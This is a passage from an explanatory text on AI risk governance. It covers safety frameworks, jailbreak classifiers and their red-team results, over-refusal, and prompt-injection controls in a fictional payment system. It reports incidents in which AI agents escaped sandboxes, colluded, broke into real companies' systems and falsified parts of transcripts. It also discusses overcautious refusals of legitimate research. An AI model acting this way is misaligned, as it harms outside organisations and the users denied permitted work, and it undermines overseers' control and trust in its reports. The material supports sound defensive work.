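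It is less reassuring that OpenAI recognised the ability only after it had trained a model that might have it, because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and that the framework set no level of assurance for its safeguards. As with the protection of weights, a developer needs to have the controls for the next level ready before a model reaches it.

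### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns much of this procedure into commitments. It applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on all such providers, and signatories can use the Code to show that they meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

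At each step, a company that has signed must do the following:

1. **Framework.** It writes down its risk tiers, defined largely by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It also estimates when its models will pass the tiers they have not yet reached.
2. **Identification.** It looks for systemic risks from its model. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
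3. **Analysis.** It tests the model, builds risk models, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and monitors the model after release. It normally has to involve independent evaluators as well.
4. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with its tiers, adding a safety margin, and doesn't go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.
5. **Mitigation.** It adopts safeguards that hold up under attack. It also names the attackers against whom it will protect the weights, including outsiders who don't work for a state and the company's own staff.
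6. **Reporting.** It gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model and tells the office about serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and longer for most other harms.

The Code lets each developer define its own risk tiers. Unlike in nuclear security, the company proposes the standard and a public authority, the AI Office, reviews it. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code but start their safeguards at different levels of risk. The Code also requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, which is useful because it makes the company describe the next danger before a model poses it.

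### Constitutional classifiers, from threat to test

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the safeguard with the most published test results. They are AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers.

Anthropic assumes an attacker who has a basic technical background, uses the ordinary product and wants help with a known chemical or biological weapon. Making one would take many correct answers from the model, so Anthropic worries most about a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that gets past the safeguards for nearly any question. In 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, explaining that a universal jailbreak was more likely than stolen weights to give many people an unguarded model.

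A testable requirement is therefore that testers, given a stated amount of time, do not find a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a fixed set of forbidden questions. This allows an occasional bad answer, which is reasonable when an attacker needs a long series of answers but would be unacceptable where a single failure does the harm, as with a payment to a fraudster.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a system for blocking harmful content. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of harmless and harmful examples, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's question. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.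 When the rules change, staff edit the constitution and generate new training data.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so the researchers built a cheaper version. When they tested 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. In a public trial of this version in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

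Anthropic described the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. It evaluates each answer together with the question. To save computation, a very simple classifier checks the main model's internal signals in every conversation and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

| | Classifiers of 2025 | Successor of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | One in the public trial | None in about 1,700 hours of testing, but one serious weakness |
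| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |

The hours are not directly comparable because the testers and their methods differed. Such a test can show only that a certain number of people failed in a certain number of hours. Anthropic accounts for this limit in its policy by aiming for safeguards that are hard to bypass reliably and for long, and by acknowledging that it can't guarantee success against attackers who adapt.

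The classifiers are also just one layer of the plan on Anthropic's policy page, first published in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The other three are access controls, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and rapid repairs when somebody finds a jailbreak. Anthropic also built an automated attack system to find more weaknesses itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared this system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, and concluded that it had met its goal of at least matching the participants.

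In an independent comparison, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. The attacks combined techniques that were already public, so a skilled attacker with new ideas might do better.

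### Who bears the cost of wrongful refusals

Refusals are not spread evenly across users, so a filter with a low average refusal rate can still block many of one group's requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, and biologists make one request in 1,000 but receive half of the refusals. The filter would then block a quarter of their requests. A developer should therefore measure refusals separately for the groups most likely to meet them.

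Anthropic has adjusted its filters several times in response to this problem. It sells the same underlying model as Fable, which anyone can use, and as Mythos, which has fewer restrictions and is available to vetted organisations. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring sensitive work such as virology and toxicology.

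Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version nevertheless says that the company chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests, which would block some harmless ones. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reported in November that biology blocks had dropped by about a further 40% and cyber blocks by about 60%. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier refusals had not protected anyone.

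The purchasing team can have the same problem because it rents its model from a provider. For example, a laboratory supplier's invoice might list a toxin used in medical research, and the provider's filter might stop the model from reading it. The payment software would then receive no valid order number and send the invoice to a clerk. The design handles this only because the team planned for wrong or missing answers.

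### The evidence on novices

The best test of the CB-1 threshold would be to give novices a model and see what they can do in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the first randomised trial of this kind in mid-2025 and published it in February 2026. It gave 153 people with little experience of biology a series of laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

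The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This is evidence against the 10-point improvement that Righetti supposed in his risk model, at least for the AI models of that time, but it is barely compatible with AI doubling the success rate. In its own analysis of the separate tasks, Active Site estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

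The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The models of 2026 were more accurate, so if bad advice was one of the main obstacles, that obstacle is already shrinking.

The need for hands-on skill may be another obstacle, since written advice can't teach everything about laboratory work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on this obstacle, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. However, better advice doesn't guarantee better results in the laboratory, and only a new trial with current models could show how much difference it makes.

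Results from written tests are more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. The novices apparently used only part of the models' ability, which may help explain the laboratory trial's result. This gap is also a reason to expect that result to change, because an agent that plans the work itself leaves fewer decisions to the novice.

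### The evidence of real misuse

Developers also learn from what people try to do with their products. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of work that could have supported biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one, a classifier blocked a request to draft a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily, and Anthropic linked the work to a military institute. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary that automatically sent refused requests to other companies' less strict models. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

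In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using the strongest models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help.

Both cases involved work with legitimate uses, such as vaccines, and neither shows that anyone built a weapon. They also look quite different from the CB-1 scenario, which describes a novice, because the users were doing professional research and at least one had links to an institution. This difference is a reason to put more effort into vetting organisations and into the CB-2 scenario. The cases are only weak evidence that novices aren't trying, because a novice who asks vague questions is harder to notice.

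Several independent experts also told the New York Times that chatbots had given them worrying answers, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm. Even if the information is public, a model can save an attacker time by selecting and combining it.

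Most misuse is far less catastrophic, and developers handle it with usage rules instead of capability thresholds. For example, The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that after repeated attempts to use Claude for weapons software, Anthropic extended its ban on weapons work to the software and components that make weapons function. The new rules took effect on 12 November 2026.

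### Precaution and legitimate research

As with protecting weights, the main reason to act on uncertain evidence is that safeguards take a long time to build. A developer also can't recall an answer once a user has it. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) argues that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. It proposes nine measures that work together, including better screening of people who buy biological materials, because no single safeguard is enough. With several measures in place, a filter doesn't have to stop every attacker to be worthwhile.

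One argument against filters is that they stop honest researchers while attackers use other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes an example in which a researcher's colleague, an expert in the subject, wanted a summary of a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but every other model in the comparison answered. The colleague rated one open-weight model's answer, which cost five cents, as highly as any other. According to SFist, some scientists also fear that tighter limits would slow the development of medicines.

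A filter's usefulness depends on what help an attacker can get elsewhere. If an open-weight model is just as helpful, refusing mostly inconveniences honest users. But refusing can deny an attacker something valuable when the filtered model is clearly better, as it seems to have done in the bird flu case. The filtered model's lead may last only months, so developers need to compare their models with the best open ones regularly and relax filters that no longer achieve anything.

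A developer can switch on safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, and still block only the few kinds of help that would remove an attacker's main obstacle. Anthropic cut its biology blocks by 85%, which suggests that its filter could be narrowed considerably. Researchers who need the blocked material should be able to get access within days, after a check on who they are and where they work. With these limits, the precautionary approach is right, because a delayed research summary is a small loss compared with an epidemic. However, the developer can't know that the losses are small unless it measures whom it is refusing.

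## Testing the requirements and revising them after incidents

The purchasing team's redesigned system passed every test in the requirements table. A year later that result may mean little, because the company may be using a different model or new software, or facing more capable attackers. The team needs to know how strong the evidence from each test was and which changes would invalidate it.

### Keeping a usable record

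The team's traceability record now also lists the assumptions behind each result and the events that would make the result expire. The table shows two entries with invented details.

| | Redirected payment | Misread invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat or hazard | Hidden text sends a payment to a fraudster | The model misreads the amount on a scan |
| Requirement | The service pays each order only to the supplier named on it, at the account in the register | The model misreads at most 1% of amounts |
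| Control | The payment service looks up the account itself | The choice of model, and a comparison with the order |
| Test and result | A script in place of the model asked for a fraudster's account 500 times. No money went there | 300 scans, no misread amounts |
| Assumption | No other program can instruct the bank | The 300 scans resemble what suppliers send |
| Expires when | Somebody changes the payment service or opens another route to the bank | The provider changes the model, or many suppliers change their invoices |

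If the provider changes the model, the team can search the last row for "model" to find the tests it has to repeat. It doesn't have to repeat the first test, because that test used a script instead of the model.

Detailed records matter more for AI than for ordinary software, because a model may respond differently when investigators try to reproduce a failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a NIST workshop in May 2026. In its account of the workshop, NIST stresses the need to record in detail the models, data sources, agents, credentials and outside suppliers that an organisation uses.

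### What a clean test shows

The model misread none of the 300 scans, but its error rate is probably not zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of reading all 300 correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, provided that the trials are independent. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit. If the model had misread one scan, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

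An error rate of up to 1% may be good enough for honest invoices. The model reads 6,000 invoices a year, so it would misread up to 60 amounts, and the payment service would send most of those to a clerk because they wouldn't match the order.

The same 1% is much worse when a single success is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the provider offers a new model that ignored the hidden instructions in all 300 of the team's hostile test emails, and a manager suggests going back to the old design, in which the model supplied the account number. If each of the year's 40 or so hostile emails has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. To show that this yearly chance is below 5%, the team would have to show that the success rate per email is no more than about 0.13%, which takes roughly 2,340 trials without a success.

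Test emails are also rarely independent. If the team wrote ten emails and made 30 small variations of each, the variations of one email would tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the team has only ten independent trials, and ten trials with no successes can't rule out a success rate of 25%.

Even 2,340 independent trials would not justify the manager's plan. The calculation assumes that each attack is a random draw from the same pool as the test emails, but a fraudster chooses which email to send and reuses whatever works. Once one email has succeeded, the success rate for the next may be close to 100%. Studies have repeatedly found that defences which stopped nearly every attack in a fixed test failed once attackers adapted to them.

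The team uses success rates to compare models and to notice when one gets worse, but not to justify removing a control. It also replaces some of the 300 test emails each time, because if it kept adjusting the system until it passed the same ones, it would eventually learn little from them.

The script is a better test of the payment requirement because it already behaves as badly as an attacker could want. One payment to the wrong account would be a failure, however many successful runs came before it. But the test result depends on the assumption that no other program can instruct the bank, which the team has to check separately. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies discovered that similar assumptions about their tests were false.

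### What OpenAI had assumed

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to contain them. The models escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand.

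OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

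The table lists assumptions that OpenAI's staff seem to have made, judging by these accounts and the technical report OpenAI published the same day. Some were explicit parts of the design, while others can only be inferred from what the company left out.

| Assumption | What proved false | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox that has passed its tests will hold | The agents combined weaknesses that nobody had known about | Regular automated attacks on its own controls, and a design that allows for the failure of any one part |
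| Agents without a direct internet connection cannot get online | They got online indirectly | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, enforced by two independent layers |
| Agents in separate sandboxes work separately | They shared a supporting service and communicated through it | Isolation or replacement of shared services, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| An agent that cannot do a task will stop | The agents rarely gave up | Training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
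| These evaluations don't need the monitors that read a model's reasoning | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning as they planned the attack | Such monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| Staff will recognise a serious event and act | They saw several signs and let the evaluations continue | Escalation rules, clearer authority to stop a run, and a time limit for deciding |

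The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because a task that nobody can solve looks like a flaw in the test rather than a danger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A designer can easily add a requirement that every task given to an agent has an acceptable way to end in failure.

OpenAI had several chances to correct its assumptions before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff told them they didn't have to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but within about a day agents had got back online by another route. The leaders who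 handled the outage did not know how important the messages were. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

It is hard to tell how well the new controls will work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it also improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident, so detecting this incident is weak evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar one. The company also found that the software and instructions it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But these evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, so if one in 10,000 still misbehaved, there would be several.

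OpenAI says a primary motive for the attack was to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer. The agents had worked out the answers within hours, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

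Wijk and colleagues also examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. These statements may refer to different records, but either way a tester should keep the evidence somewhere the agent can't write to.

The independent investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and did not assess the company's fixes. Most of the evidence that the fixes work therefore comes from OpenAI.

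### What Anthropic had assumed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the review began on 23 July. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

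Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises in which they had to break into a practice system. According to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner, had left the internet connection on, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

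The barrier was missing in this case, unlike the one OpenAI's agents defeated. A stronger sandbox design would not have helped if nobody checked that the partner had switched it on. A testable requirement would be that the software tries to contact an outside address before each run and does not start if it gets a reply. Until it read the contract, the purchasing team had similarly assumed that its model provider would give notice of every change.

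Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. Sampling works well for finding common errors but poorly for finding rare, serious ones. For those, it is better to search every record for a specific sign, such as a connection to an outside address.

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach for a designer, because assigning blame to a supplier in a contract doesn't keep a model off the internet. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports tighter controls on evaluation and monitoring. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also paused training,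 strengthened its security procedures and changed its organisation.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident". According to National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

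An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If the purchasing assistant split an invoice to avoid the second approval without being told to, that could be a control incident. It would not be one if hidden text in an email had told the assistant to split the invoice, because the agencies treat prompt injection as a kind of instruction.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of the advice |
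|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents the least access they need, hold drills, assess the risks before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Define what each agent may do, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Stopping unwanted activity | Keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and pause similar agents as well |
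| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Rebuild from verified copies, replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying the government. 10. Sharing information publicly | Notify third parties even if they were not the final target, and report near-misses voluntarily |

The seventh practice most directly addresses OpenAI's mistake in early July, when it resumed its evaluations after repairing the weaknesses it knew about. Replaying the incident is a useful minimum, but it would only have confirmed that the old route was closed, and the agents found a new one. A team should also let testers look for other routes before it restarts. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before they are put into use.

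According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume runs only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The practices let leaders decide what level is acceptable, so an organisation that adopts them still needs limits like those set by the purchasing company's finance director.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies had already published their guidance on agents in May, so National Law Review is wrong to call the document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agentic AI. The article also predicts that the practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for judging whether a design was reasonable, which is more plausible.

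NIST is planning broader guidance too. IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, sets out a plan to update SP 800-61, the agency's main publication on responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The double payment in the purchasing company's threat list would belong in the second part, since it doesn't involve an attack. The plan has no deadlines, so a team that needs a procedure now will have to write its own.

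### The organisations on the receiving end

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for leaving out the third parties whose systems agents break into. Its author is the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in persuading these companies to do more. He says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

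The criticism is partly fair. The eighth practice tells AI developers to notify affected parties and share timelines with them, so the agencies did consider these organisations, but they gave them no advice on preparing for an incident. The author also objects that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but omit the accounts and credentials through which an agent acts. This point is useful to the purchasing company because it can see every use of its own logins, even though it can't see inside its provider's model.

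He also says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so one that learned of a breach after four months would have no record of what the intruder did.

The purchasing team still deletes suppliers' full emails after 90 days, but it now keeps a year of access logs for the payment service and the supplier register. The logs contain much less sensitive material than the emails and would show whether an intruder had changed anything.

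### What should count as an incident

Staff can disagree about what is "reasonably foreseeable" during an event, when they are busy and have good reasons to keep a test running. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition that requires less judgment. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would write a "national security case", a version of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and order improvements.

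The main advantage is that an event can count as an incident before anyone is harmed. Ortega points out that the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research already cover near-misses or early signs of harm. If OpenAI had written down the claim that agents under evaluation cannot reach the internet, the events of 26 May would have contradicted it more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega's proposal applies only to publicly released systems, so it would not have covered OpenAI's internal model. He notes, however, that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

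The definition depends on how well the developer writes its claims. A vague claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is hard to weaken, so a developer that wants few incidents has a reason to write vaguely. But detailed claims may lead to many reports about trivial events.

The 24-hour deadline is also open to dispute. At NIST's workshop, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum represents AI developers, who would have to meet those deadlines, but OpenAI's experience supports the concern, since the company took more than a month to publish its full technical report. Requiring a short notice within a day and a longer report later would mostly solve this. The Forum also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the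 ability to respond, so a company should consider whether paperwork in the first hour would delay its response.

Ortega's definition works well for a design team even without the government agency. The team already has a list of claims in the requirements and assumptions of its traceability record. Anything that contradicts one of them is an incident, whether or not it caused harm.

### A procedure for revision

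In this invented example, the purchasing team decides in advance which events will prompt a review of the design, much as the US military does with its critical intelligence parameters. Each trigger has an owner, a deadline and a rule for stopping.

| Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed test, or any event that contradicts a requirement or assumption | Head of payments | 30 minutes to decide whether to stop, five working days to revise the record | Clerks use the manual form unless somebody shows that the alarm is false |
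| A change to the model, the software or anyone's permissions | Lead programmer | Before the change goes live, or the same day if the provider gave no notice | The new version processes no invoices until it passes |
| A report of a new attack or a more capable attacker | Security engineer | Ten working days | Stop if the attack works on a copy of the system |
| An incident at another company | Security engineer | Five working days to check for the same false assumption | Stop if the company has made it too |
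| Six months without a review | Finance director | One month | None |

Under its new rules, OpenAI expects responders to the most severe kind of alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under such a rule, the on-call staff of 27 June could have let the agents continue only with evidence that their activity was harmless, provided that somebody had classed the alarm as that severe.

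A rule like this only works if an organisation can stop without losing too much. The model handles about 24 invoices a day, and clerks practise doing its work by hand every quarter, so the purchasing company loses a few hours to a false alarm. A developer that halts a large training run may lose far more, which makes people reluctant to stop it. Giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the run's schedule would reduce the pressure to keep going.

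The owner records every trigger, including those that turn out to be harmless, because several small events may share a cause. METR similarly wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

After any repair, the team repeats its old tests as well as the new one, since a repair can break something that used to work. The scripted tests take minutes, so the team runs all of them. It repeats the slower tests of the model's reading only if the record shows that the change could affect their results.

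### One trigger at the purchasing company

Every week, the team sends an email containing an unusual phrase, then searches the model's inputs for later emails to check that no text has carried over. One Monday, the search finds the phrase in a later input.

The on-call engineer can't show that the alarm is false, so after 30 minutes the clerks switch to the manual form. By lunchtime the lead programmer finds the cause. The previous Tuesday, a colleague added the last five correctly read invoices to every input as examples, because this helped the model read poor scans. The change should have triggered a review, but the colleague thought of it as a small improvement in accuracy.

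This counts as an incident under Ortega's approach because it contradicts a written requirement. It is probably neither a control incident nor a near-miss by the agencies' definitions, since nobody has lost any money and no agent has done anything it wasn't instructed to do.

The record shows that the system failed a second requirement, because the five examples gave the model other suppliers' amounts. The payment service's checks still worked, so a fraudster could not have redirected a payment. At worst, hidden text in one invoice could have made the model misread later ones.

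The team removes the examples that afternoon and repeats its tests. An accountant checks the roughly 100 invoices that the system processed after the change and finds nothing wrong. On Wednesday the head of payments approves the restart.

The team then makes two revisions. The team now searches for the planted phrase before every software release as well as once a week, and the release system blocks any change to the model's input until the security engineer approves it. The colleague's idea was still good, so the team writes five fictitious invoices to use as the examples. The new version goes live after it passes the old tests and reads 300 new scans.

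## What conformity with a framework shows about safety

Suppose a customer asks the purchasing company whether its payment system is safe. The company replies that it follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and that an auditor has certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. (This exchange is fictional, like the company.)

Conformity means meeting the stated provisions of a framework, standard or law. If a company's claim of conformity is true, the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records, but it could have done all of this with an unsafe design. How far conformity supports a claim of safety depends largely on what the framework requires.

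### How the developers' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on those demands. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, a company received 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

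Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Part of risk management | Example of what the researchers looked for | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A process for finding risks that nobody has listed | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | A stated maximum level of risk | 17% | 39% |
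| Treating risks | Safeguards that the company specifies in advance | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | A risk officer and internal audits | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors. Its overall score would be 54%, which Stelling and colleagues take as a sign that the industry could do much better now. That estimate is probably too high, partly because the highest of twelve partly subjective scores may be the one graded most leniently. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The case that companies could improve now is strongest for governance, because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. For risk analysis, some of the necessary methods may not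 exist yet.

The scores are based on what companies have written and don't measure whether they follow it. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers also checked only that a commitment existed and didn't judge its quality, so a company could score well for defining thresholds even if they were far too high.

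Rankings depend heavily on the method. Meta scored 21% in the study but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. The study is therefore good evidence that the frameworks promised little that an outsider could check, but weak evidence about which company is safest.

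### Threats missing from the list

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. This gap is central to the argument of *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published it, but the views are the authors' own.

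Collman and colleagues compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those they still can't detect. They reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. The developers had done the most on the first task, some work on the second, and almost nothing on the third.

Collman and colleagues argue that a framework should help a developer estimate its chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, detect it, or provide adequate safeguards. The framework should also lead to an estimate of the residual risk. None of the five frameworks did this. According to the paper, the developers thereby imply that any risk they haven't addressed is small enough to ignore.

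Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company thought people did not yet understand this ability well enough. Poor understanding of a risk is a reason to give a wide range when estimating it, and can't justify assuming the risk is low.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies other omissions in the first version of Anthropic's policy. The policy considered one model at a time, although several models that are harmless alone might cause a catastrophe together. It also covered only harm that a model causes directly, so it left out cases such as a model contributing to a war by speeding up an arms race.

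No list of threats can be complete, so designers need some controls that don't depend on one. The purchasing company's daily cap of €100,000 limits the loss even from a fraud that nobody foresaw. People can also improve a list over time. Collman and colleagues say that people who investigate accidents and near misses in the petroleum industry try to turn unknown risks into documented ones, each with a plan or a manager's signature.

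This reply works well for a payment system, whose losses the company can cap, but less well for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn from it, which is what worries Collman and colleagues most. They think extinction-level disasters are very likely, though they say readers can accept their criticism without sharing that belief. The criticism also doesn't support the belief, because a developer's failure to estimate a risk is not evidence that the risk is high.

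### Processes without results

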